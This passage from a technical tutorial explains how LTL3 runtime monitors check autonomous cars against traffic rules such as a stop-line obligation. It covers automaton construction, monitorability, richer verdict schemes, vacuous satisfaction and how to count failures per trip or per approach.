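| Yes | Yes | ? |
| Yes | No | true |
| No | Yes | false |

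The case of two "no" answers cannot arise, because every infinite trace either satisfies a formula or violates it.

Bauer and colleagues show that after every finite trace the machine outputs exactly the LTL3 verdict. Suppose the break automaton, after reading the trace u, could be in a state that passed the emptiness test. Then it accepts some infinite continuation σ from that state, so uσ violates φ and the verdict cannot be true. If it could not be in any such state, no continuation violates φ, and the verdict must be true. The same reasoning with the keep automaton determines when the verdict is false.

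For the stop-line rule, the product has 3 × 4 = 12 pairs, but only four can occur. Two contain `stuck` and output false. The other two, `idle` with {`watch`} and `open` with {`watch`, `armed`}, output "?".

Minimisation then merges states that give the same outputs for every later input. It merges the two false states, since the verdict never changes after either. The states `idle` and `open` both output "?", but they stay separate because `{c}` leads from `open` to false and from `idle` back to `idle`. The result has three states and is the unique smallest deterministic machine for this formula.

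### Why the verdict comes as early as possible

The monitor's output matches the definition after every step, so it outputs false at the first step after which no continuation can keep the rule, and true at the first step after which every continuation keeps it. Logicians call a trace with a final verdict of true a good prefix and one with a final verdict of false a bad prefix. The monitor detects the shortest such prefix.

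Some other methods report violations later than an LTL3 monitor because they wait for what *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2010) calls an informative prefix, a trace that "tells the whole story" of the violation without further reasoning. Consider a speed rule with a contradictory exception, `G(¬speeding ∨ (X s ∧ X ¬s))`. The exception requires the car to be both stationary and moving at the next step, so it never applies, and the rule amounts to `G ¬speeding`. An LTL3 monitor outputs false as soon as the car speeds. A method based on informative prefixes needs one more step to detect the contradiction. If the exception were `F false` ("eventually something impossible happens"), that method would never report the violation.

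Kupferman and Vardi do not expect to see such formulas often in practice. Bauer and colleagues concede that an early verdict can be harder to explain to a user, since the trace alone may not show why the rule failed.

### The stop-line machine

The finished machine starts in `idle`. The table gives the next state for each of the eight possible sets:

| Set read | From `idle` ("?") | From `open` ("?") | From `false` (false) |
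|---|---|---|---|
| `{}` | `idle` | `open` | `false` |
| `{a}` | `open` | `open` | `false` |
| `{s}` | `idle` | `idle` | `false` |
| `{c}` | `idle` | `false` | `false` |
| `{a, s}` | `idle` | `idle` | `false` |
| `{a, c}` | `false` | `false` | `false` |
| `{s, c}` | `idle` | `idle` | `false` |
| `{a, s, c}` | `idle` | `idle` | `false` |

In a program, the table shrinks to a few lines that run once per step:

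```
if state != false and (state == open or a):
    if s:     state = idle
    else if c: state = false
    else:     state = open
```

Some rows are worth checking before using the machine. `{a, c}` occurs if the car enters the zone and crosses the line between two observations, and the machine correctly fails it. `{s, c}` should never occur, because `s` means that the car is standing behind the line. If faulty data produce it, the machine treats the car as having stopped. To make this case a violation instead, an engineer can write the obligation as `¬c W (s ∧ ¬c)`.

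Here is the machine on three drives:

| Drive | Trace | States after each step | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops, then crosses | `{} {a} {} {s} {c}` | `idle`, `open`, `open`, `idle`, `idle` | ? |
| Fails to stop | `{} {a} {} {c}` | `idle`, `open`, `open`, `false` | false |
| Meets no stop line | `{} {} {}` | `idle`, `idle`, `idle` | ? |

The car that rolls through gets its verdict at the step when it crosses. The other two drives both end in "?" and in the same state, so the machine cannot distinguish them afterwards, whatever input follows. To tell them apart, the monitor needs extra outputs that record whether the rule was ever triggered and what happened after that. During the approach, the state is more useful than the verdict, because a program can read the state `open` and determine that the car still has to stop.

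A published example confirms the table. *Translating an LTL formula into a monitor*, a tutorial for Spot, a software library for LTL and automata, gives a machine for `G(press → red W green)`, which means that after someone presses a button, a red light stays on until a green one comes on. This is the stop-line rule if `press` stands for `a`, `red` for "not `c`" and `green` for `s`. Spot's machine has two states, with the same moves as `idle` and `open`. It has no `false` state because it signals a violation by having no possible move. Spot builds its monitors from the formula but not its negation, so they detect violations but do not output true. This makes no difference for the stop-line rule, where true never occurs.

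Spot's own example uses `G(press → red U green)`, with the stronger until, and produces the same machine. Replacing W with U also leaves the LTL3 monitor of the stop-line rule unchanged. With U, `open` is no longer an accepting state of the keep automaton, but it still passes the emptiness test because the car could always stop later. A car that turns off before the line therefore stays at "?" under both formulas, even though its complete infinite trace violates the version with U. Running the monitor on test drives will not reveal that U was written in place of W, so a reviewer has to check the formula itself.

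The LTL3 Tools, a free set of programs by Andreas Bauer, carry out the whole construction and draw the result, with inconclusive states in yellow, violations in red and satisfied states in green. Their input language has no weak until, so the rule has to use the definition "until, or always":

`[](a -> (((! c) U s) || [](! c)))`

Here `[]` stands for G, `!` for "not" and `||` for "or".

### How large a monitor can get

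Translating a formula of length n into a Büchi automaton can produce a number of states exponential in n, and the subset construction can increase that number exponentially again. In the worst case, the monitor has on the order of 2^(2^n) states. Minimisation does not always help, because for some formulas even the smallest monitor is this large.

Kupferman and Vardi prove the double-exponential lower bound with a formula about binary words. As an analogy, suppose that every vehicle leaving a car park must have a number plate that the entrance camera recorded earlier, and that each plate has n binary digits. The formula can compare plates digit by digit, so its length grows only with the square of n. A deterministic machine must store which plates have entered. There are 2^n possible plates, so there are 2^(2^n) possible collections of them, and the machine needs a state for each. With five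 digits, that is more than four billion states. For a formula of length m, the proven lower bound is therefore doubly exponential in the square root of m. Bauer and colleagues quote a higher bound, without the square root.

An engineer can avoid the second exponential by determinising on the fly. The monitor stores a list of the states that the two nondeterministic automata could currently be in, and updates it at every step. It outputs false when the keep automaton has no viable state left, and true when the break automaton has none. For the stop-line rule, the list needs five bits, one for each state in the two automata. Bauer and colleagues implemented their monitors this way. They still build the Büchi automata and run the emptiness tests in advance, since the tests would take too much computation during a run. Determinising on the fly takes more work per step, because the monitor has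 to update every state on the list instead of looking up one entry in a table.

Their measurements suggest that the worst case is rare. They built monitors for 54 LTL formulas, all those that a monitor can settle in a widely used collection of specifications from real software projects. Every finished monitor had fewer states than the two Büchi automata together, and usually about as many as the formula had symbols. Building the full machine in advance can therefore save memory as well as time. However, each new proposition doubles the number of possible sets, and so the number of rows in the table. Three propositions give eight rows, and ten would give 1,024. Tools therefore usually label each move with a condition such as "`a` without `s` or `c`".

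The construction also works for some logics other than LTL, and only the translation into Büchi automata changes. Leucker applies it to concurrent systems, where independent events may be recorded in either order, and obtains monitors whose verdict does not depend on that order. The size of these monitors can grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials.

Formula progression works without an automaton by rewriting the formula after each step into what the rest of the trace must satisfy. The stop-line rule φ remains φ while the car is on open road. After `{a}` it becomes `(¬c W s) ∧ φ`, and after `{s}` it becomes φ again. If the car crosses before stopping, the formula becomes false.

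The formula has to be simplified as it is rewritten. Otherwise, every approach that ends with the car turning off before the line would add another copy of `¬c W s`. Amjad and colleagues report that simplifying at each step keeps formulas manageable in most practical cases, although some still grow exponentially. They also prove that progression gives the same verdicts as LTL3 if the monitor detects every formula that has become certainly true or certainly false. Fast simplifiers miss some of these. For example, `X s ∨ X ¬s` is true from the start, but a simplifier that works on one step at a time detects this only a step later. A complete check would again require the automata and their emptiness test.

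Progression also shows why the stop-line machine is so small. However long the drive, only three formulas can remain, and these are the machine's three states: φ, `(¬c W s) ∧ φ` and false. If a car turns off before each of two lines without stopping, it has two open obligations, but they are identical and one stop meets both, so the monitor only has to store whether an obligation is open.

A rule that involves counting needs more states. If the law required a three-second halt and the monitor received ten observations a second, the machine would have to track how many consecutive steps the car had been still. That takes 30 open states instead of one, for counts from 0 to 29, even if `s` and `c` never occur together.

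## Which rules a monitor can ever settle

For some rules, a monitor outputs "?" however long the car drives. An engineer can identify these rules before deployment by checking which verdicts the monitor's finished state machine can output.

### Good, bad and ugly prefixes

A good prefix makes the verdict permanently true, and a bad prefix makes it permanently false. Bauer and colleagues also define the ugly prefix, a trace that no finite continuation can turn into a good or bad one. Once a monitor has read an ugly prefix, it outputs "?" whatever the car does next.

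Many inconclusive traces are not ugly. For `¬crossing U still`, the trace `{} {}` is inconclusive, but the next set could lead to a pass or a fail. Every finite trace is an ugly prefix of `G F still`, which requires the car to stand still infinitely often. After any number of halts, the car could keep halting forever or never halt again, and no finite continuation rules out either.

Bauer and colleagues call a formula monitorable if it has no ugly prefix, which means that a final verdict stays possible until the monitor outputs one. A monitorable formula may still never get a final verdict. For example, `G ¬speeding` is monitorable, but its monitor outputs "?" forever if the car never speeds.

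### Checking the machine before deployment

An ugly prefix leads the machine into a "?" state from which it can never reach a final verdict, "true" or "false". A program can find these states by searching from each "?" state for a path to a final verdict. Ferrando and Cardoso add this search after the usual construction, and its running time is polynomial in the size of the machine. In the stop-line machine, `{a, c}` leads from `idle` to `false` and `{c}` leads from `open` to `false`, so both "?" states can reach a final verdict.

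A rule that begins with `G` is monitorable if an engineer can invent one short drive u that makes the monitor output false. If the car drives any other trace and then repeats u, it breaks the rule, so every trace has a continuation that settles the rule. A rule that begins with `G` therefore has either no ugly prefixes or only ugly prefixes.

It is less clear how hard it is to decide, without building the machine, whether a monitor can ever settle a rule. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010) argues that memory polynomial in the length of the formula is enough. *A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata* (2015) nevertheless treats the exact difficulty for LTL as open, and the lecture notes *Runtime Verification* give exponential memory as the best known upper bound. This matters little for a stop-line rule with a three-state machine.

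### Safety, co-safety and what lies beyond them

A formula is a safety property if every infinite trace that violates it has a bad prefix, so a monitor can detect any violation after finitely many steps. It is a co-safety property if every infinite trace that satisfies it has a good prefix. `G ¬speeding` is a safety property and `F still` is a co-safety property.

Safety and co-safety properties are both monitorable. If a trace is not a good prefix of a safety property, some continuation violates the property, and a monitor can detect that violation after finitely many steps. The same argument applies to co-safety properties, with bad prefixes in place of good ones and satisfaction in place of violation.

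Some safety monitors can report satisfactions, and some co-safety monitors can report violations. Ferrando and Cardoso write that neither is possible, which is true of the two examples above but not in general. `¬crossing W still` is a safety property, and its monitor outputs true once the car stands still. `¬crossing U still` is a co-safety property, and its monitor outputs false if the car crosses before standing still.

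Bauer and colleagues use `((p ∨ q) U r) ∨ G p` to show that some monitorable formulas are neither safety nor co-safety properties. As a road example, let `p` stand for driving in a lane, `q` for driving on the hard shoulder and `r` for leaving at an exit. The formula then allows a car to use the hard shoulder only if it later leaves at an exit, while a car that always stays in a lane may drive on forever.

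| Drive | Trace | Formula | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in a lane forever | `{p} {p} {p} …` | Holds | "?" forever |
| Stays on the hard shoulder forever | `{q} {q} {q} …` | Fails | "?" forever |
| Uses the shoulder, then exits | `{p} {q} {r}` | Holds | True at the exit |
| Drives off the road | `{p} {q} {}` | Fails | False at the last step |

The drive that stays in a lane satisfies the formula without a good prefix, so the formula is not a co-safety property. The drive on the hard shoulder violates it without a bad prefix, so it is not a safety property. It is still monitorable, because while the verdict is "?", the car can exit or drive off the road at the next step, and either would settle the verdict. An endless run of "?" would mean that the car had kept the rule if the formula were a safety property, but here the car may have kept or broken it.

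The formula joins a co-safety property and a safety property with "or". Amjad and colleagues prove that every formula built from such properties using "and", "or" and "not" is monitorable. For "and", one can extend any trace until it settles the first part. If that part is false, the whole formula is false. If it is true, a further extension settles the second part.

A rule that joins clauses with "and" can be monitorable even when one of its clauses is not. `G ¬speeding ∧ G(a → F s)` is monitorable because speeding at any time makes it false. Its second clause alone is not monitorable, so a monitor for the whole rule would in effect check only the speed. Engineers should therefore test the monitorability of each clause separately.

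### What this means for traffic rules

| Rule | Formula | Can become true | Can become false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car never speeds | `G ¬speeding` | No | Yes |
| The car stands still at some point | `F still` | Yes | No |
| The car does not cross any stop line before stopping | `G(a → (¬c W s))` | No | Yes |
| A stop eventually follows every arrival | `G(a → F s)` | No | No |
| A stop follows every arrival within three seconds | `G(a → F[0,3] s)` | No | Yes |
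| The car eventually settles in the right lane for good | `F G right_lane` | No | No |

A monitor can never output true for a rule of the form `G ψ` unless the rule forbids nothing. If it output true after some trace, every possible continuation would have to satisfy ψ. Any trace can be a continuation, so no trace could violate ψ.

A monitor can never settle `G(a → F s)`, the rule that whenever the car arrives at a stop line (`a`), it eventually stops (`s`). The rule can't become false, because if the car rolls through a line, its next stop still satisfies `F s`, even if that stop is at another line an hour later. Nor can it become true, because a car that has stopped every time so far could still arrive at another line and never stop again.

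This also explains why the monitor for the stop-line rule stays the same when U replaces W. The version with U is equivalent to `G(a → (¬c W s)) ∧ G(a → F s)`. The first conjunct is a safety property, which the monitor checks. The second is a liveness property, which no finite trace can rule out, so it adds nothing to what the monitor can detect. Amjad and colleagues re-prove the classic result that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property.

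Adding a deadline turns the unmonitorable rule into a safety property. At ten observations a second, a three-second deadline is 30 steps, so the formula becomes `G(a → (s ∨ X(s ∨ X(s ∨ …))))` with 30 nested uses of X. Its machine has 32 states: `idle`, 30 countdown states and `fail`. An arrival without a stop moves it from `idle` to countdown state 30. Each further step without a stop lowers the count by one, and a stop returns the machine to `idle`. If the count is 1 and the next step has no stop, the machine moves to `fail`.

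If a second arrival occurs during the countdown, the monitor needs no extra states, because the older deadline runs out first and a single stop meets both deadlines. At 100 observations a second, the monitor for the same rule needs 302 states.

The three-second deadline changes the rule, though. Rule 171 sets no time limit, so the monitor would wrongly fail a car that creeps through the zone for four seconds and then stops behind the line, or one that turns off before reaching it. If a car rolls over the line one second after arriving, the verdict comes two seconds after the crossing. The formula with W avoids these errors and the delay because it requires the car to have stopped by the time it crosses the line. An engineer should look for such an event before choosing a time limit. The German rule on returning to the right lane after overtaking has no such event, so a monitor for it needs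 a time limit.

### After the first violation

A monitor's output never changes after a final verdict. This works well for a program that must never start a thread too early, but poorly for a long drive. If a car rolls through the first of forty stop lines, the monitor outputs false from that line on, whether the car then stops correctly at the other 39 or at none of them.

The share of failed drives also depends on how long the drives are. If a car misses one stop line in a hundred, independently each time, about 10% of its drives with ten stop lines will fail, but about 63% of its drives with a hundred. A fleet on long urban routes would look far worse than the same cars on short ones. An engineer can avoid this by restarting the monitor for each episode.

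### Finer verdicts

Formulas with ugly prefixes are common, making up 43 of the 97 in the collection from software projects that Bauer and colleagues used. Researchers have proposed several richer sets of verdicts so that monitors can report more about such formulas.

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, split "?" into "presumably true" and "presumably false". Their logic, RV-LTL, keeps every final verdict of LTL3. Where LTL3 outputs "?", it falls back on a two-valued reading for finite traces, as if the drive ended at the current step. These are the results for the stop-line rule with U:

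| Situation | LTL3 | RV-LTL |
|---|---|---|
| After an hour on the motorway | ? | Presumably true |
| After forty correct stops | ? | Presumably true |
| Approaching a line | ? | Presumably false |
| Just after turning off before the line | ? | Presumably false |
| After rolling through a line | false | false |

The new verdicts show whether an obligation is still open, which is useful when a test ends mid-approach. But "presumably" does not express a probability. With W instead of U, the car approaching the line gets "presumably true" because it has not yet crossed.

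Robust LTL (rLTL) distinguishes degrees of violation. *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (Mascle, Neider and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a drone that must stay stable but has a shaky take-off. An LTL3 monitor permanently outputs false after the take-off, whereas the rLTL monitor also reports partial satisfaction once the drone has stabilised. For "always p", the logic has five grades: `p` holds always, at all but finitely many steps, infinitely often, at least once, or never. The monitor reports these grades as four answers, each yes, no or still open.

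All 43 problem formulas are monitorable in this sense, but this sense is less demanding. For `G F still`, a single halt settles one of the four answers. On a finite drive, the monitor for `G in_lane` can only settle "always" as no and "at least once" as yes. A car that drifts out of its lane for one second can therefore get the same result as a car that weaves for the whole drive.

Robust LTL is more useful for rules with an assumption, such as `G markings → G in_lane`, which means that if the lane markings are always visible, the car always stays in its lane. One moment without markings makes this formula permanently true, so an LTL3 monitor's verdict stays the same whatever the car does afterwards. Under robust LTL, if the markings disappear briefly, the car may leave its lane only for a comparably brief time. In plain LTL, an engineer can avoid the problem by writing `G(markings → in_lane)`.

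Ferrando and Cardoso keep LTL3 but replace "?" with "give up" once the monitor has read an ugly prefix, so that the system can reclaim the monitor's memory and computing time. In one of their examples, a rover inspects a nuclear facility. If it meets high radiation, it must eventually move to a decontamination zone, and the monitor outputs true once the rover gets there. If it meets medium radiation, it must keep inspecting tanks forever, and the monitor outputs "give up".

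*A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) describes a similar case, `p ∧ G F p`, which fails at once if `p` is false at the first step and otherwise can never be settled. This partial monitoring helps little with traffic rules that begin with `G`, because they either have no ugly prefix or can never be settled, which is already clear before the car moves.

*Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) replaces most "?" verdicts with a prediction of true or false and a confidence score. The method assumes that the system is a Markov chain, which moves between finitely many states with fixed probabilities. The monitor must observe these states and know a lower bound on the probability of any possible move.

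The monitor builds a chain from the states and moves seen so far and finds the group of states in which the system is now circulating. It then predicts the verdict that would follow if the system stayed in that group forever. It also gives the prediction a score, which is a lower bound on how many times more likely the recorded trace is under the monitor's chain than under any chain in which the prediction might be wrong. The score is at least `(1/(1 − p))^m`, where m is the number of times the system has left the least-visited state of the group. With p = 0.01, this bound is 2.7 after 100 departures and about 150 after 500.

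With probability 1, the prediction is eventually correct and the score then grows without limit. These guarantees are hard to apply to a car in traffic, because its monitor does not observe the full state of the surroundings and nobody knows the probability of the rarest event. A correct prediction is also only as useful as the formula. For `G(a → F s)`, a car that keeps stopping at only one line in ten gets "true".

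Another option is a logic for traces that end. Gianola, Montali and Winkler (2026) explain in *Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties* that the right logic depends on whether the run eventually terminates. A drive does, and at its end `G(a → F s)` is false if no stop followed the last arrival. Under this logic, `F G right_lane` means only that the car is in the right lane at the last step. The paper's monitors also output a violation before the end if no finite continuation can repair it. This approach suits recordings, provided that the file ends because the trip ended and not because the recorder failed.

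### The case for three values

LTL3 always gives equivalent formulas the same verdict, but RV-LTL may not. In LTL, `¬X s` and `X ¬s` are equivalent, since both mean that the car is not standing still at the next step. After a single observation, LTL3 outputs "?" for both, while RV-LTL outputs "presumably true" for the first and "presumably false" for the second. Bauer and colleagues accept this inconsistency so that a formula and its negation always have different verdicts, which LTL3 does not guarantee.

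For the stop-line rule, the finer schemes also add little, because the machine's state already shows directly whether the car still has to stop, even when the rule uses W, the correct operator. If a rule such as `G(a → F s)` cannot be settled, adding a deadline or a limiting event gives it a verdict that someone can act on, whereas "presumably false" does not specify how long the car may take.

RV-LTL and partial monitoring also do not distinguish a car that has stopped correctly at forty stop lines from one that has met none. RV-LTL outputs "presumably true" for both, and partial monitoring outputs "?" for both.

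## Adding the not-applicable verdict

A monitor needs a separate verdict for a rule that never came into force, because otherwise the rule would count as passed. Engineers who verify computer chips call this problem vacuous satisfaction, and they encountered it long before anyone monitored cars.

### Vacuous satisfaction

The formula `G(req → F ack)` requires a circuit to acknowledge every request. Any system in which no request ever happens satisfies it, as Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016) point out in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*. If a mistake in the model of the circuit blocks all requests, a model checker reports success without checking any acknowledgements. Hardware engineers call this antecedent failure, because the antecedent (the "if" part) is never true.

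Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM reported in 1997 that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In their experience, a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the circuit's surroundings.

A vacuous result, in which a rule's trigger never occurs, is often harmless on the road. A monitor checks only one drive, and an hour on the motorway without a stop line is normal. The result becomes suspicious only if every drive in a test programme produces it. In model checking, a trigger that never occurs is almost certainly a mistake, because the checker covers every run that the model allows.

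The usual test for vacuity is to replace part of the formula with "false", which makes the formula stricter, and check whether the trace still satisfies it. If it does, that part played no role in the result. The stop-line rule `G(a → (¬c W s))` has three parts worth replacing:

| Part replaced with "false" | Stricter formula | Drives that still satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| The whole obligation, `¬c W s` | `G ¬a` | Stays on the motorway |
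| The stop, `s` | `G(a → G ¬c)` | Stays on the motorway; turns off before the line |
| The ban on crossing, `¬c` | `G(a → s)` | Stays on the motorway |

A car that enters the zone, stops and then crosses satisfies none of the three, so its drive tested the rule. The car that turns off is a borderline case because it triggered the rule and obeyed it but never had to stop.

Dokhanchi and colleagues apply this idea to cyber-physical systems, which are software-controlled machines such as cars and medical devices. Requirements for these systems often contain time limits, and engineers test them on recorded signals. They define signal vacuity for this setting and give an algorithm that finds test traces that satisfy a requirement only vacuously. They also describe an older method for finding vacuous passes in test suites, which removes transitions from the automaton of an LTL formula. In the stop-line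 machine, this could mean deleting every transition on `a`. If a set of test drives still passes, none of them reached a stop line.

Some formulas are vacuous before any test begins. Dokhanchi and colleagues asked people who knew temporal logic to formalise a requirement that a vehicle exceed a speed of 100 at some time in the first 30 seconds and then stay above it for 20 seconds. One respondent with a background in formal logic wrote:

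`F[0,30]((v > 100) → G[0,20](v > 100))`

The formula is true for every possible drive. If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the "if … then" is true at that moment, which is enough for "eventually". If the speed is above 100 throughout, the "if … then" is true at the start. A car that stays parked therefore passes. The formula should use "and" instead of "if … then".

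### A conditional that can be void

In ordinary logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. In the 1930s the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proposed a three-valued conditional, which is true if A and B are both true, false if A is true and B is false, and void if A is false. Similarly, someone who bets that a horse will win if it runs gets the stake back if it doesn't run.

| Car arrives at a line | Car stops before crossing | Ordinary "if … then" | De Finetti's conditional |
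|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | True | True |
| Yes | No | False | False |
| No | – | True | Void |

The third value means "not applicable". The share of true results among the remaining results is a useful rate because it is the proportion of arrivals at which the car stopped.

A drive has thousands of steps, most of them void, so the monitor needs a rule for combining their verdicts. In de Finetti's own table, "true and void" is void, so a single step on open road would void a drive with forty correct stops. Quasi-conjunction instead ignores void steps unless every step is void. A drive then fails if any arrival fails, passes if at least one arrival passes and none fails, and is not applicable if there were no arrivals.

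### Why LTL3 loses the difference

The stop-line machine ends in `idle` both after a drive on open road, `{} {} {}`, and after a correct stop, `{a} {s} {c}`. An LTL3 verdict depends only on which continuations satisfy the rule, and these are the same after both drives. Minimisation therefore represents both with one state.

A second formula can show whether the stop-line rule has ever been in force. The LTL3 monitor for `F a`, "the car enters an approach zone at some point", outputs "?" until the first arrival and "true" from then on. An engineer can run this monitor next to the stop-line monitor, combine the two into a single machine with a "not applicable" output, or start a new monitor at each arrival.

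### A fresh monitor for each episode

For a rule of the form `G(trigger → obligation)`, the engineer builds an LTL3 monitor for the obligation alone. For the stop line, the obligation is `¬c W s`. A copy of this monitor starts at every step where the trigger holds and reads the set at that step first.

The monitor has the same three states as the one for `¬crossing U still`, and its outputs translate directly into verdicts:

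| Monitor | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Outputs "true" | Pass |
| Outputs "false" | Fail |
| Outputs "?" | Pending |
| No copy ever started | Not applicable |

Without the `G`, each approach can end in a final pass, which the monitor for the whole rule can never output.

This works best if the obligation can become true as well as false. Under the motorway rule, `G(motorway → G ¬charge)`, the electric van must never charge again once it is on a motorway. A copy of the monitor for this obligation can output "false" but never "true", so if the van obeys the rule, the verdict stays pending until the trip ends. The engineer then has to decide whether reaching the end of the trip counts as a pass.

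### One machine with four states

The other repair is a single machine that judges the trip as a whole. Running the stop-line monitor and the monitor for `F a` together gives 3 × 2 = 6 pairs of states. Two of them cannot occur, because a car cannot have an open obligation or a failure before its first arrival. The remaining four are:

- `never`: the car has not yet arrived at a stop line (not applicable)
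- `open`: the car still has to stop (pending)
- `obeyed`: the car has met every obligation so far (pass)
- `failed`: the car has crossed a line without stopping (fail)

| Set read | From `never` | From `open` | From `obeyed` | From `failed` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `{}` | `never` | `open` | `obeyed` | `failed` |
| `{a}` | `open` | `open` | `open` | `failed` |
| `{s}` | `never` | `obeyed` | `obeyed` | `failed` |
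| `{c}` | `never` | `failed` | `obeyed` | `failed` |
| `{a, s}` | `obeyed` | `obeyed` | `obeyed` | `failed` |
| `{a, c}` | `failed` | `failed` | `failed` | `failed` |
| `{s, c}` | `never` | `obeyed` | `obeyed` | `failed` |
| `{a, s, c}` | `obeyed` | `obeyed` | `obeyed` | `failed` |

The program barely changes. It is the three-state program with `obeyed` in place of `idle`, and it starts in `never`, a state to which it cannot return:

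```
if state != failed and (state == open or a):
    if s:      state = obeyed
    else if c: state = failed
    else:      state = open
```

During a trip, only `failed` is final. "Not applicable" and "pass" are provisional, since the next arrival can change either of them. Whichever one holds when the trip ends becomes the verdict.

Here are both repairs and the original LTL3 monitor on a trip with three stop lines, where the car rolls through the second:

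`{} {a} {} {s} {c} {} {a} {} {c} {} {a} {s} {c}`

| Steps | Event | Episode monitors | Four-state machine | LTL3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open road | None | `never` | ? |
| 2–3 | Approaches line 1 | First pending | `open` | ? |
| 4–6 | Stops, crosses, drives on | First passes | `obeyed` | ? |
| 7–8 | Approaches line 2 | Second pending | `open` | ? |
| 9–10 | Rolls through | Second fails | `failed` | false |
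| 11 | Approaches line 3 | Third pending | `failed` | false |
| 12–13 | Stops and crosses | Third passes | `failed` | false |

The four-state machine is enough to find trips that contained a violation. The episode monitors are better for measuring how well the car handles stop lines, because they record two passes and a fail where the machine ends with only the fail.

### Restarting and overlapping triggers

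After a fail, an episode monitor should return to its waiting state so that the next trigger can start a new episode. For the stop line, this takes one bit of memory and two counters:

```
if open or a:
    if s:      passes = passes + 1; open = false
    else if c: fails = fails + 1;   open = false
    else:      open = true
```

If `open` is still true when the trip ends, one episode is pending. If it is false and both counters are zero, the rule was not applicable. `c` may stay true for several steps while the car drives over a line, but the program still counts one failure because only `a` can start an episode.

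Rules without a trigger need more care because the number of failures depends on when the monitor restarts. If a monitor for `G ¬speeding` restarted at the step after each violation, ten seconds of speeding at ten observations a second would count as 100 failures. If it restarted only once the car had slowed to the limit, the same ten seconds would count as one failure.

A new trigger can also arrive while an episode is open. In the trace `{a} {} {a} {c}`, a car turns off before one stop line and then rolls through another. If each trigger started a fresh monitor, both monitors would output "false" at the last step, and the log would show two failures although the car ran only one line. The program above merges the two approaches and correctly counts one failure, but its log is missing one approach.

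The proposition `c` does not identify which line the car crossed. An engineer can give each line an identifier from the map and run a separate monitor for each one. A simpler fix is to add a proposition that becomes true when the car leaves the approach zone without crossing, and to close the episode at that point. Such an episode should not count as a pass, because the car never had to stop.

Another option is to evaluate the rule when the car crosses, by checking whether it has stopped since entering the zone. Each crossing then counts as one episode, and approaches where the car turns off before crossing are not counted. However, this monitor cannot show during the approach that the car still has to stop.

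Overlaps are more common for rules with deadlines. Under the safe-distance rule of Maierhofer and colleagues, a car has three seconds to restore its distance after another vehicle cuts in. If two vehicles cut in, one second apart, two deadlines run at once. Every trigger could add another running copy of the monitor, but copies in the same state behave identically from then on, so a tool only has to store how many copies are in each state. A monitor with 30 countdown states needs at most 30 such counts.

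### Counting the trips that tested the rule

Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 trips. On 40 of them the car comes to at least one stop line, and on 2 of those it rolls through. The failure rate is 0.2% over all trips, but 5% over the trips that tested the rule. Only the second figure describes how the cars behave at stop lines, because even a car that ignored every stop sign would not have broken the rule on the other 960 trips.

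Dividing failures by all trips can reverse a comparison between software versions. Suppose the next version also makes 1,000 trips, but mostly on motorways, so only 10 include a stop line, and the car fails on 1 of those. The failure rate over all trips halves, from 0.2% to 0.1%, while the rate over the trips that tested the rule doubles, from 5% to 10%. Counts this small need a confidence bound before anyone draws conclusions from them.

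Pending episodes also affect the rate. If 3 of the 40 trips ended while the car was still approaching its only line, 37 trips have a definite result, and the failure rate is 2 in 37, or 5.4%. Counting the other three as passes or failures would bias the rate, so a report should list them separately.

The failure rate can also be calculated per approach. If the 40 trips contained 160 approaches and the car failed at 2 of them, it failed at 1.25% of approaches. This is the rate to use when comparing fleets on long and short routes.

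The program that collects the verdicts must also keep "not applicable" separate from "pass". A script that checks only for "fail" counts the 960 untested trips as passes again.

### Deciding when a rule applies

Harper and colleagues attach environment conditions to each check, specifying the type of road or surroundings where it makes sense. Checks written for motorways, for instance, do not apply in towns. Without such a filter, some checks fail for no good reason, which Harper and colleagues call "nuisance failure" results. A check for smooth braking, for example, fails whenever the car has to accelerate.

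Their checker outputs only pass or fail, however, so a check can pass simply because the situation it covers has not arisen. In one experiment, they analysed video of a human driver who began to overtake on a road where a dip and a slight bend concealed an oncoming vehicle. Three of their four checks concerned this vehicle, for example whether it was outside the car's stopping distance. All three passed while the car was pulling out, because no oncoming vehicle was in view. About six seconds into the manoeuvre the vehicle appeared, and all three failed at once.

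The early passes were vacuous, but "not applicable" would also have been a poor verdict, because a driver who cannot see far enough ahead should not overtake, whether or not anything is coming. Harper and colleagues write that the distance the driver could see should have been used in place of the distance to the next oncoming vehicle. The rule on a clear road ahead applies to every overtaking manoeuvre, so the start of the manoeuvre should trigger it, not the sight of another vehicle.

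Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *No driver, No Regulation?*, make applicability part of the monitor's structure. They wrote an online monitor for Chinese traffic law that runs inside the car. Someone who checks recordings can pick scenes that suit each rule, but an online monitor meets situations in no fixed order, so it has to work out which rules apply. Yu and colleagues therefore give each article of the law a "trigger domain". The monitor starts to judge the car on an article only when its trigger is true. These are three of the motorway articles, slightly simplified:

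| Article | Trigger | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 78, speed | The car is on the main carriageway | Speed is within the limits for the lane |
| 80, following distance | The car is on the main carriageway and there is a vehicle in front | More than 100 m at over 100 km/h, otherwise more than 50 m |
| 82.3, lane lines | The car overlaps a lane line | The overlap does not last too long |

The domains are layered, so one article can reuse the checks of another. Overtaking has three stages: moving out, passing and moving back. The first and last use the lane-change checks, which include the check on lane lines.

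Yu and colleagues tried the monitor on two sets of recordings from China. AD4CHE contains motorway traffic, including congested sections, and SIND covers a junction with traffic lights. They ran the monitor on each vehicle in turn, as if it were installed in that vehicle. They used the recorded driving to derive numbers that the law doesn't give. During a lane change, for instance, vehicles overlapped the line for 0.8 to 8.8 seconds. The monitor allows six seconds, which was long enough for 99.92% of vehicles.

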